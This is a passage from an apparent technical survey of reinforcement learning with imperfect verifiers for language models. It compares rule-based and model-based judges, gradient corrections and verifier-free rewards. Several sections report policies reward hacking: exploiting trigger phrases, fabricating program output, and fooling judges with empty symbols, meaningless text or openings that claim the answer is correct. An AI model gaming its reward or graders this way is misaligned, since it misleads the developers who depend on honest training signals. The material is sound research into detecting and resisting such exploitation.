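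Some systematic false positives barely matter. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by C. Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, in which weak programming tests accepted some wrong programs. Training reward rose by 8.37 points, while accuracy on new problems hardly changed. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit gaps in the tests.

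A policy can often learn to avoid systematic false negatives. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that rejected every answer in English, so nearly all correct answers failed at first. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese and then learned arithmetic, though later than usual. OLMo3-7B learned to produce answers that the language detector misclassified. But if a verifier rejects every answer in a whole subject, the policy cannot avoid the errors and learns nothing in that subject.

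### Errors the policy can exploit

In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the outcome depended on how often the trigger appeared before training and on whether it went along with right answers. They measured the second property with the trigger's conditional advantage,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A_i^*$$

where $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain trigger $t$, and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that a perfect verifier would give response $i$. A negative value means that responses with the trigger are worse than average.

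They then trained about 60 policies, each with a verifier that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these runs show the range of outcomes:

| Responses with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase with a negative conditional advantage ruins training because the policy learns the bad behaviors that accompany it. With the programming term in the first table, for example, the policy began to write code it could not run and then made up the output. A rare phrase with a negative conditional advantage tends to disappear, since right answers without it earn the reward more often.

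Training plateaus when the verifier rewards a phrase that accompanies right answers. The policy learns to use the phrase in every response, so every response gets the reward, all advantages become zero and learning stops. The same happened when the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, and its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps.

How reliably a trigger works also matters. Suppose responses with the trigger are always wrong and earn the reward with probability $f$, while the policy's other responses are right with probability $a$. The trigger earns more reward on average only while $f$ is greater than $a$. A trigger that works half the time therefore stops being worthwhile once the policy is right on half the problems, but one that always works earns at least as much as answering without it, however accurate the policy becomes.

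This simple comparison roughly matches the results for the programming term. When the verifier rewarded the term every time, training collapsed. When it rewarded the term 80 percent of the time, training was much slower, and Qwen3-1.7B began to collapse before partly recovering. At 50 percent, the policy did not exploit the term and learned almost normally. A verifier with somewhat random verdicts may therefore be safer than one that makes the same mistake every time.

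Reducing the number of verifier errors does not always improve training. When Egashira and colleagues accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, they halved the range of wrong answers that passed. The policies still ended up worse, especially OLMo, probably because the reward pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

An exploit also does harm only if the policy produces it during training. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the programming term, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. A verifier is therefore hard to certify in advance, since a different policy may find a weakness that the first one missed.

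Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step turned most plateaus into delays, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct work.

Real judges can fail in similar ways. Plesner and colleagues replaced the programming tests with language models that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 87.1 percent. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 70.4 percent and then fell to 65.2 percent while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of correct results, so recall alone was a poor guide to how useful they were for training. The decline looks like the policy exploiting the smaller judge's errors, but they did only one training run with each judge and did not identify a specific exploit.

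Gupta and Joshi describe a clearer case in mathematics, where five of ten runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed and the policies mostly ended up submitting no solution. Huang and colleagues also found that accurate verifiers can be easy to exploit, and they saw similar problems in general science.

### "Good enough" or "destructive"?

Plesner and colleagues call an imperfect verifier good enough, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data destructive. Gupta and Joshi resolve most of this conflict by pointing out that the two papers study different errors. Plesner and colleagues inverted rewards at random, with new errors each time a question came up. Zhu and Kang used wrong answer keys that stayed the same throughout training and matched the model's own mistakes. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

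Comparing J across two studies supports this conclusion. Flipping the rewards for 40 percent of questions gives an average J of 0.2. In Lv and colleagues' experiment, this lowered a Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 3.8 points. With half the keys wrong, the average J is likely to be higher, because a wrong key rewards only the wrong answers that match it. Yet Zhu and Kang found a loss of more than 3 points on the same benchmark, even with the best of several training algorithms. The comparison is rough because the two groups trained different models.

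The disagreement is also partly about what counts as a large loss. Three or four points look small next to a 67-point gain from a start near zero, but large to Zhu and Kang, whose policy gained only about 9 points from correct keys beyond what it gained from learning to box its answers.

Gupta and Joshi attribute to Plesner and colleagues the advice to put precision first, but leave open whether developers should follow it. The latest version of the Plesner paper does not support this advice as a general rule. The experiment that varied the two error rates separately cannot show which kind of error is worse, because swapping the rates leaves the distribution of advantages practically unchanged.

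### Correcting the gradient

If the error rates are known, the training algorithm can try to compensate for them. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, derived two ways to do so. The backward correction replaces the reward $r$ with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - F}{J}$$

where $F$ is the false-positive rate. For the verifier in the earlier examples, which accepts 80 percent of right answers and 42 percent of wrong ones, an accepted response now gets +1.53 and a rejected one gets −1.11. Right answers then average exactly 1 and wrong ones exactly 0, as they would with a perfect verifier.

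The corrected reward is right on average, but individual rewards vary more. The gap between the two possible rewards grows from 1 to $1/J$, or 2.6 in this example, so the correction amplifies the noise along with the signal. GRPO's normalization would undo the correction, because subtracting the group mean removes $F$ and dividing by the standard deviation removes $J$. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers therefore apply the correction after normalization. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

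The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $1-T$, where $T$ is the true-positive rate. It changes the weight of each response in the update so that the average update points in the same direction as with a perfect verifier. The following weights do this:

$$w = \begin{cases} 1-T & \text{if the verifier accepts} \\ -T & \text{if it rejects} \end{cases}$$

With the same verifier, accepted answers get a weight of +0.20 and rejected answers get −0.80. The average weight is then 0 for right answers and −0.38, or −J, for wrong ones. Lowering the probability of wrong answers raises the probability of right ones, so the average update is J times the clean one. A developer can estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck about 10 percent of a rule-based verifier's rejections.

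The gains have been largest when the errors fit the method's assumptions. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised Cai and colleagues' score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated both error rates from labeled examples and corrected for them, gaining up to 6.7 points in mathematics with reward models as verifiers.

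Neither correction can identify which questions have wrong keys. If half the keys are wrong, and the verifier accepts on average 50 percent of right answers and 15 percent of wrong ones, the backward correction gives every accepted response a reward of +2.43 and every rejected one −0.43. On a question with a wrong key, the wrong answer that matches the key gets +2.43 and the right answer gets −0.43, so the correction makes the harmful update larger.

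Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction with half the answer keys wrong and gave it the true noise rates. It did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO, and neither did four other modified algorithms. Repairing the answer keys did work. On the database queries, policies trained on the repaired data scored 5.1 to 16.3 points higher than those trained with the forward correction.

### Which errors do knowledge questions produce?

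Most verifier errors on knowledge questions are probably systematic. A rule-based verifier that cannot match a synonym will reject it every time. The policy can learn to avoid some of these rejections, for instance by using the expected units or format. But it can't predict which of several correct phrasings the answer key contains, so it may get no reward on many questions with text answers.

A judge's factual errors are systematic too. A judge that wrongly accepts the claim that protamine reverses warfarin will tend to reward it whenever it comes up. If the policy already makes the same error, the reward reinforces it, much as Zhu and Kang's wrong keys do.

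A few isolated errors of this kind may do little harm. If 10 percent of the answer keys in a science dataset were wrong and the effect were the same as in Zhu and Kang's mathematics runs, the policy would lose about 1.5 points. Blind spots that cover a whole subject are more dangerous. For example, a judge that can't check claims about law may reward responses for sounding authoritative, and the policy can exploit this error by imitating that tone on every legal question.

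Training runs with real judges suggest that the judges' errors do more harm than random ones. Gupta and Joshi report that in Yan and colleagues' experiments, judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, such as the one Yan and colleagues built, 81 percent accuracy means a J of 0.62. If the errors were random, a policy should still learn well at that level, since Plesner and colleagues' policy lost only about 2 points at a J of 0.4.

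Results from random flips are therefore probably too optimistic for knowledge questions. Almost all the experiments used mathematics or code, and 44 of the 46 policy-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used a Qwen model. Some Qwen models improve on mathematics benchmarks even with random rewards, which makes their tolerance of noise harder to interpret. The GPQA test is the main experiment outside mathematics and code, but it used random noise on multiple-choice questions with an exact answer key. A closer test would keep the wrong verdicts on each science question fixed throughout training, as Zhu and Kang did in mathematics.

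## What happened when models were trained on general questions with different verifiers?

Several research groups have trained the same model on the same general questions while changing the verifier. Model-based verifiers usually led to better policies than rules alone, by about two to four points on MMLU-Pro. However, rules alone often produced more than half of the total improvement, and a model-based verifier that the policy learned to exploit produced none.

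### Three verifiers on the same questions

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on WebInstruct-Verified three times and tested each resulting model on GPQA Diamond. In one run, math-verify alone decided the rewards. In the other two, a language model rechecked every answer that math-verify had rejected. One of these runs used General-Verifier, and the other used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that they had fine-tuned as a verifier.

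| Verifier during training | GPQA Diamond | Right answers out of 198 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 36.4% | 72 |
| Rules alone | 41.4% | 82 |
| Rules, then General-Verifier | 45.0% | 89 |
| Rules, then the fine-tuned verifier | 35.9% | 71 |

General-Verifier's lead over rules alone is 3.6 points, or seven questions, which could easily be chance. The lead is more believable because General-Verifier also led by about two points, averaged over six benchmarks, in the same comparison on two mathematics datasets. The two model-based verifiers are 18 questions apart, which is almost two standard errors.

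To check whether the policy was exploiting its verifier, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the policy's responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint against the reference answers. After about 200 steps on WebInstruct-Verified, the fine-tuned verifier's rewards rose above GPT-4o's, and the gap reached about 0.2. The verifier was then wrongly rewarding at least one response in five. The policy's score on GPQA Diamond stopped rising and later fell. In the mathematics runs with this verifier, the policy had learned to submit a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or a long string of meaningless text.

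Fine-tuning raised this verifier's recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on mathematics answers that math-verify had rejected. But it was fine-tuned only on mathematics answers, while General-Verifier was trained on answers to WebInstruct-Verified questions, so part of the difference on general questions may come from the verifiers' training data.

### How much does a model add to rules?

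Ma and colleagues built General-Verifier from answers they had collected while making their dataset, when Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted every question eight times. They had Gemini compare its answers with the human-written ones, write out its reasoning and give a verdict, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to reproduce these comparisons. Their filtering ensured that every question could supply both right and wrong answers. But all the answers were genuine attempts, so General-Verifier had little chance to learn to reject nonsense.

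To measure its effect, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 120 steps with General-Verifier and for 120 steps with a rule-based verifier built on math-verify. SuperGPQA is an exam that covers 285 graduate disciplines.

| Accuracy in percent | Before training | Rules | General-Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 51.6 | 58.1 | 60.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 26.3 | 37.9 | 39.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 25.4 | 30.1 | 30.5 |
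| Mathematics (average of seven benchmarks) | 22.5 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

General-Verifier's two-point lead on MMLU-Pro is about three standard errors, while its lead on GPQA Diamond is only three questions. The MMLU-Pro score leveled off after about 60 steps with the rule-based verifier but was still rising at step 120 with General-Verifier, so longer training might have shown a larger difference.

Training with rules alone achieved 76 percent of the gain on MMLU-Pro and 89 percent on GPQA Diamond, although the rules accepted only 22 percent of the answers that Gemini marked correct. One reason may be that part of the reward didn't depend on the verifier. In both runs, a response without a recognizable final answer got −0.5, which teaches a base model to finish its answers properly. The rise in mathematics from 22.5 to 50 percent within 120 steps also looks more like the model learning to present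 what it can already do than acquiring new skills.

Ma and colleagues also compared training on all subjects with training on the mathematics questions alone, using General-Reasoner's usual verifier.

| Policy and training data | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | SuperGPQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all subjects | 58.9 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics only | 56.9 | 32.8 | 29.8 | 49.1 |
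| Qwen2.5-14B, all subjects | 66.6 | 43.4 | 39.5 | 53.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, mathematics only | 64.8 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 48.6 |

The wider range of subjects added about two points on MMLU-Pro, as much as the better verifier did in the other experiment. On SuperGPQA it added about four points, while the better verifier added 0.4. The two experiments used different base models, so this comparison is only rough.

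The GPQA Diamond figures are particularly uncertain. What appears to be the same 7-billion-parameter policy scores 34.3 percent in this table but 38.8 percent in Ma and colleagues' main results. This nine-question difference is larger than General-Verifier's lead over rules in either study.

### Yes-or-no verdicts and graded scores

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on a broader set of subjects. They started from ExamQA, a collection of 638,000 Chinese college exam questions in fields such as medicine, law, economics and engineering. They removed the answer options and translated the questions into English. The resulting reference answers averaged about four words. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 of the questions and tested it on 6,000 others.

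The researchers compared a rule-based verifier, which required an exact match, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and RM-7B, a smaller verifier they had trained on the larger model's verdicts. RM-7B's 160,000 training examples came from an earlier reinforcement learning run, so they included a policy's answers as they changed during training. Both models returned a verdict without writing any reasoning.

For each model, Su and colleagues tried two kinds of reward. The graded score is the probability that the model assigns to "right", divided by its total probability for "right" and "wrong". The yes-or-no reward is a single verdict drawn from the same probabilities. The table gives accuracy on the test questions for three training algorithms. REINFORCE and RLOO are simpler relatives of GRPO. The policy scored 15.0 percent before training.

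| Reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 24.2 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, yes or no | 26.6 | 28.4 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, graded | 30.3 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| RM-7B, yes or no | 27.3 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| RM-7B, graded | 31.2 | 30.0 | 30.3 |

With yes-or-no rewards, the models beat exact matching by 1.8 to 3.1 points. Graded scores added another 1.5 to 5.3 points. The standard error of each result is about 0.6 points, so most of these differences are too large to be sampling error.

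Graded scores probably help by removing random noise. If the verifier gives a response a 70 percent chance of being right, the reward from a single verdict is 1 in seven cases out of ten and 0 in the rest. The graded score is always 0.7, the average of many such verdicts.

This explanation fits Su and colleagues' results in mathematics, where graded scores changed accuracy by only −0.8 to +0.8 points. Of the 3,000 RM-7B scores they examined on the MATH dataset, 91 percent were below 0.1 or at least 0.9. When a score is that close to 0 or 1, a single random verdict adds hardly any noise.

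Model-based verifiers still helped in mathematics. With yes-or-no rewards, they beat rule-based ones by 3.1 to 5.9 points, compared with 1.8 to 3.1 points on the exam questions. The form of the answer again mattered more than the subject. The reference answers in this set averaged 34 to 54 words and often mixed the answer with explanation, so exact rules could not handle them.

The ExamQA results have a weakness because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also graded the test. A policy that learned to exploit this model's errors, directly or through RM-7B, would have received credit for wrong answers on the test too. People agreed with 93 percent of the model's verdicts on a sample of 500 answers, which leaves some room for such errors.

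Multiple-choice exams avoid this problem. On MMLU-Pro, the policy's accuracy rose from 40.3 percent to 45.9 with exact matching and to 50.0 with graded scores from either Qwen2.5-72B or RM-7B. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 22.1 percent to 26.6 with exact matching or RM-7B and to 27.5 with Qwen2.5-72B. The four-point lead on MMLU-Pro is well outside the sampling error, but it combines the effects of a better verifier and graded scores.

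These figures can't be compared across papers. Before any training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.4 percent on GPQA Diamond in Huang et al., 29.3 percent in Ma et al. and 22.1 percent in Su et al. This 14-point spread presumably comes from differences in prompts, sampling and answer extraction, and it is larger than any effect of changing the verifier on this benchmark.

The choice of verifier mattered more as training went on. When Su and colleagues increased the training data from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy on ExamQA rose from 30.8 to 35.0 percent with RM-7B but fell from 26.2 to 16.9 percent with exact matching, almost to the policy's starting accuracy. Random errors should only have slowed learning, so they can't easily explain this drop. The policy may have adapted to the exact-match rule in a way that made it answer fewer questions correctly, but Su and colleagues do not identify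 the cause.

### One verifier, opposite results

General-Verifier gave the best result in Huang and colleagues' experiment but the worst in one by Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026). In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers on two datasets, DeepScaleR and the Principia Collection. DeepScaleR consists of competition mathematics problems with mostly short numerical answers. The Principia Collection has 248,748 synthetic graduate-level problems in mathematics and physics, whose answers are equations, matrices, sets and similar objects. The average covers eight tests, including GPQA Diamond.

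| Verifier | DeepScaleR: average | DeepScaleR: GPQA | Principia: average | Principia: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 28.7 | 44.6 | 16.3 | 32.3 |
| General-Verifier | 29.9 | 45.7 | 9.5 | 31.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5 | 46.1 | 31.8 | 43.6 |

Before training, the policy averaged 13.3 percent and scored 18.1 percent on GPQA Diamond. When training on DeepScaleR, the choice of verifier made little difference. Training on Principia with General-Verifier lowered the policy's average and reduced its score on the AIME 2024 competition from 12.5 to 0.4 percent. Its GPQA score still rose, but it had started below what guessing would earn, so much of the rise could come from better formatting.

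Aggarwal and colleagues also had people judge 168 answers on which math-verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. General-Verifier agreed with the human verdict in 82.7 percent of these cases and GPT-OSS-120B in 95.2 percent. The precision and recall figures imply that each model correctly accepted 69 answers, while General-Verifier wrongly accepted 14 and GPT-OSS-120B only 2. The two verifiers therefore differed mainly in how many wrong answers they accepted.

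GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage on Principia because it had also written the answer key, by majority vote over eight attempts. Answers in its own style may be easier for it to judge. That could explain part of its lead, but not why training with General-Verifier made the policy worse.

Yan and colleagues found a similar result in their experiments, where judges hurt the policy at 81 percent accuracy or less and helped it at 92 percent or more. However, General-Verifier improved the same policy on DeepScaleR, so a verifier's effect depends on the answers it has to check, and a general accuracy threshold between 81 and 92 percent is unlikely.

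Whether a verifier model works better than rules also depends on the policy being trained. Su and colleagues used the verifier RM-7B to train DeepSeek-Math-7B on their mathematics questions. The policy reached 40.6 percent with graded scores and 23.1 percent with yes-or-no verdicts, compared with 49.3 percent with plain rules. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, scored more than four points higher with RM-7B than with rules.

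The results also depend on the training algorithm. Su and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the verifier on ExamQA without training it for the task. The policy's accuracy started at 15 percent and ended at 27.1 percent with GRPO, 10.9 percent with REINFORCE and 0.3 percent with RLOO. They suggest that small models score correct answers too low. GRPO can correct for this because it divides by the standard deviation, which stretches small differences in score. But weak rewards alone should have left the other two policies near 15 percent. The fall to 0.3 percent suggests that the policy exploited the verifier or that training became unstable.

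### Which verifiers resist exploitation?

Using rules first and a model second raises the share of right answers that get a reward. Suppose rules accept 47 percent of right answers and no wrong ones, and a model accepts 80 percent of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. If their errors are independent, the combination accepts

$$0.47 + 0.53 \times 0.80 = 0.89$$

of right answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. J is then 0.79, compared with 0.47 for rules alone and 0.70 for the model alone. The extra checking is fairly cheap. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics runs, it added 25.7 percent to the training time.

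However, this arrangement does not prevent exploitation. The rules reject nearly every wrong answer and pass it to the verifier model, so a wrong answer that the model accepts still earns the reward. The verifier that failed in Huang and colleagues' experiment was the second stage of such a combination.

Verifiers that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning seem harder to fool. Huang and colleagues attacked several verifiers with 13 kinds of fake answer to 471 mathematics questions. The table shows how often three of these attacks succeeded. One of the three, misleading openings, used phrases asserting that the answer is correct.

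| Verifier | Writes reasoning | Empty symbols | Meaningless text | Misleading opening | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned verifier | yes | 29.5% | 10.6% | 35.0% | yes |
| Same model before fine-tuning | yes | 23.6% | 20.8% | 21.7% | no |
| General-Verifier | yes | 5.9% | 18.1% | 22.1% | no |
| xVerify-3B | no | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | no |

Huang and colleagues suggest that verifiers that write out their reasoning are easier to attack, because a misleading phrase can steer the reasoning before the verdict. They then used xVerify-3B as the second stage in a training run on DeepScaleR. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. The final policy scored 21.7 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 percent for rules alone and 20.4 percent for the best of the other combinations.

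They did not repeat this run on general questions. Su and colleagues' results offer some support there, since RM-7B also gives direct verdicts and the policy kept improving up to 100,000 questions. But direct verdicts alone are not enough, since the untrained Qwen2.5-7B judge that ruined two of their runs also gave them.

The table also shows that such attacks are poor predictors of what happens in training. Two verifiers that accepted meaningless text more often than the fine-tuned one showed no problems in training. Huang and colleagues think their policies were too weak to find some of the exploits. If so, training a stronger policy could fail with a verifier that looks safe today.

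As another safeguard, Ma and colleagues' reward subtracts 0.05 for each unit of difference in length between the policy's answer and the reference answer, up to a total of 0.5. Long meaningless text can therefore receive at most half the reward, even if General-Verifier marks it correct. The penalty also lowers the reward for correct answers that are much longer or shorter than the reference answer.

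### Rebuilding the questions

Developers can also write questions whose answers a simple program can check. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-to-Verification*, did this for agriculture, law and medicine. A language model extracted facts from specialist texts and linked them in a network of named things and their relations. The researchers then picked three linked items, hid one, and had the model turn the rest into a fill-in-the-blank question. The answer is the hidden item's name, which a program can compare with the policy's answer. Names can still have synonyms, so the method reduces the matching problem but doesn't remove it.

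To reward the reasoning as well, Yuan and colleagues generated a checklist of yes-or-no criteria for each question, which a 7-billion-parameter judge applied to the policy's reasoning. A right answer earned 6 points. The checklist could add up to 1 more, but only if the answer was right. The table shows what happened to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy when they removed parts of this reward.

| Reward | Agriculture | Law | Medicine | GPQA Diamond |
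|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, plus checklist if right | 62.8 | 43.3 | 78.5 | 32.5 |
| Answer only | 61.6 | 38.0 | 75.9 | 31.7 |
| Answer, plus checklist even if wrong | 53.4 | 35.1 | 72.2 | 28.2 |
| Checklist only | 43.5 | 36.9 | 66.9 | 25.1 |

With the checklist alone as the reward, the policy learned to write longer responses, which satisfied more criteria, until training ran out of memory after about 500 steps. Rewarding the checklist after wrong answers also did considerable damage, although it was worth at most a sixth as much as the right answer. Dividing by the standard deviation probably explains this, because the checklist accounts for most of the differences in reward when every response in a group is wrong.

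The rebuilt questions clearly helped in the three target fields, where the 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 3.0 to 3.5 points more than the best competing method for generating questions from the same kinds of text. Their effect on broader reasoning is less clear. The policy scored 36.6 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 35.9 percent for Qwen's instruction-tuned model. Yuan and colleagues did not train on the original material with a better verifier, so their results do not show whether rebuilding the questions works better than improving the verifier.

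Training on answers that are easier to check can produce a worse model. Aggarwal and colleagues generated problems on the same topics in three formats and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on each. The model scored 43.6 percent on GPQA Diamond after training on mathematical objects, 43.5 percent after training on numerical answers, and 29.3 percent after training on multiple-choice questions, even though multiple-choice answers are the easiest to check and GPQA is itself a multiple-choice exam. Lucky guesses and elimination during training may explain the low score, but the generated options may also have been of low quality.

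### Why does test accuracy predict training results so poorly?

A verifier's accuracy on a fixed test set sometimes predicts how well a model trained with it will perform. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to operate a phone with four sources of reward. A rule-based checker with 94.6 percent accuracy led to a best success rate of 54.6 percent. GPT-5-mini, with 92.2 percent accuracy, led to 45.4 percent. GPT-5.2 and a Qwen judge, both with 88.8 percent accuracy, led to 42.6 and 39.9 percent respectively.

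Of the last two judges, GPT-5.2 accepted fewer wrong results and rejected more right ones, and the policy trained with it did slightly better. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, tested the effect of this difference by corrupting the rewards for arithmetic problems. At the same overall error rate, their policy did worse when more of the errors were rewards for wrong answers. Missing rewards weakened the push toward right answers, while undeserved rewards also pushed the policy toward wrong answers. However, in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic runs, OLMo3-7B lost more from rejected right answers than from accepted wrong ones.

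A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which questions a judge gets wrong. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) trained policies with several judges on factual questions. The judges tended to reject the same right answers. Other judges mostly agreed with 61 to 88 percent of each judge's wrongful rejections. At the judges' default threshold, the policies learned 7 to 19 rewarded wrong answers per 100 training questions. A stricter threshold cut this to about one, but the policies then withheld answers they knew on 20 to 44 of every 100 new questions.

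In GRPO, a verifier must also distinguish between responses in the same group, because the policy learns nothing from a group whose responses all get the same score. A judge that is right about most answers in a test set can still fail to do this. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore measures how often two responses to the same question get identical rewards, separately from the judge's accuracy.

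Above all, a fixed test set contains answers from models that were not trained to produce answers the verifier accepts. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the share of answers to new problems that one judge accepted rose from 57 to 91 percent during training. Across all combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on those problems never rose by more than about one standard error, and it fell with the weakest judges. A developer can detect this gap between acceptance and accuracy only by repeatedly grading the current policy's answers with a more reliable judge, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o.

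## Can the policy's own probabilities replace the verifier?

A policy's own probabilities can replace the verifier when the reference answers are short and correct. Policies trained this way score about as well on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as policies trained with a rule-based or model-based verifier, and most of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. With long answers, the policy has so far tended either to learn nothing or to stop reasoning. The method also needs a correct answer key as much as any verifier does.

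### From a sampled answer to a probability

VeriFree, which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, works as follows:

1. The policy reads the question and writes its reasoning, but stops before the final answer.
2. A program adds the reference answer where the policy's own answer would have gone.
3. The policy processes the combined text once, which gives the probability it assigns to each token of the reference answer.
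4. The product of these probabilities is the reward.

The third step takes little compute because the policy doesn't generate any new text. The second step can go wrong because the bracket that closes the answer tag can merge with the characters after it into a different token, so the policy may receive a token sequence it would never have written. VeriFree avoids this by cutting the reasoning just before that bracket. When Zhou, Liu and colleagues cut just after the bracket instead, training became unstable.

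Call the question $x$, the reasoning $z$, the policy's answer $y$ and the reference answer $y^*$. The policy $\pi$ writes $z$ and then $y$. If only one wording of the answer is correct, a perfect verifier gives a reward of 1 when $y = y^*$ and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x,z)\,\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big]$$

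The sum's only nonzero term is the probability of the reference answer, which is VeriFree's reward. VeriFree therefore trains the policy, on average, toward the same goal as exact matching.

VeriFree's reward has the same average as an exact-match reward but varies less. Suppose half of the policy's attempts contain good reasoning, after which it gives the reference answer 90 percent of the time, and half contain bad reasoning, after which it does so 10 percent of the time. An exact-match reward is 1 or 0 with equal chance, so its variance is 0.25. VeriFree's reward is the probability of the reference answer, either 0.9 or 0.1, so its variance is 0.16. The difference of 0.09 comes from the randomness in which answer the policy samples after its reasoning.

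The same holds for the gradient, the direction in which an update moves the policy. If $G$ is the gradient estimated from one response, the law of total variance gives

$$\text{Var}(G_{\text{match}}) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\text{Var}_{y\mid z}(G_{\text{match}})\big] + \text{Var}(G_{\text{VeriFree}})$$

The first term on the right can't be negative, so VeriFree's variance is never larger. The reduction in variance is small if the reasoning nearly always determines the answer, because sampling the answer then adds little randomness.

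### Training on the answer as well

VeriFree's gradient has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x) + \nabla\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z)\big)\Big]$$

One part makes reasoning more likely when it leads to the reference answer. The other trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, with a weight equal to the reward.

How heavily a method weights the reference answer affects what the policy learns. Suppose the reasoning ends with seven apples and the reference answer is 6. Two earlier methods, JEPO and LaTRO, train the policy at full weight to write 6 anyway, which teaches it to ignore its own reasoning. VeriFree gives this case almost no weight. In the later version of the paper, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried JEPO and LaTRO on general questions. With both, the policy's reasoning shrank to almost nothing, and its accuracy fell below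 that of the untrained model.

For the reasoning part, VeriFree also subtracts the average reward of the other seven responses in the group. Without this step, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy ended more than 3 points lower on MMLU-Pro.

### How RLPR changes the reward

Yu and colleagues kept the idea but changed the reward in three ways. Their method, RLPR, replaces the product of the token probabilities $p_i$ with their mean:

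$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i} p_i$$

They give the example of a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. The product is 0.0063 and the mean is 0.537. If the first probability rises to 0.05, the product grows fivefold to 0.0315, while the mean only rises to 0.55. One unexpected word, such as a synonym in the reference answer, therefore lowers the mean much less than it lowers the product.

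However, the mean is no longer the probability of answering correctly. Each token's probability depends on the reference tokens before it, so later tokens can get high probabilities even after bad reasoning. If the reference answer is "cepheid variable stars", the policy can easily predict "variable stars" once it is given "cepheid", even if its reasoning pointed to another type of star.

RLPR's second change addresses such easy tokens. It computes the same score $r'$ for the reference answer placed directly after the question, without any reasoning, and uses

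$$\hat r = \text{clip}(r - r',\,0,\,1)$$

If $r'$ is 0.60, subtracting it and clipping negative results to zero turns scores of 0.93, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.40 into 0.33, 0.02, 0 and 0. The subtraction alone would have no effect, since a constant shift within a group doesn't change GRPO's advantages. The clipping changes training by giving zero to every response whose reasoning made the reference answer less likely.

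RLPR's third change is a filter that skips questions whose rewards have a low standard deviation, using a threshold that follows a moving average during training. These questions are usually too easy or too hard. The filter also reduces the noise that graded rewards add when every response in a group is wrong.

Yu and colleagues removed each change in turn and tested the resulting policies on TheoremQA, a set of science problems that require a theorem, and on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark.

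| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| Full RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Without subtraction and clipping | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Without the filter | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Product instead of mean | 33.5 | 34.2 |

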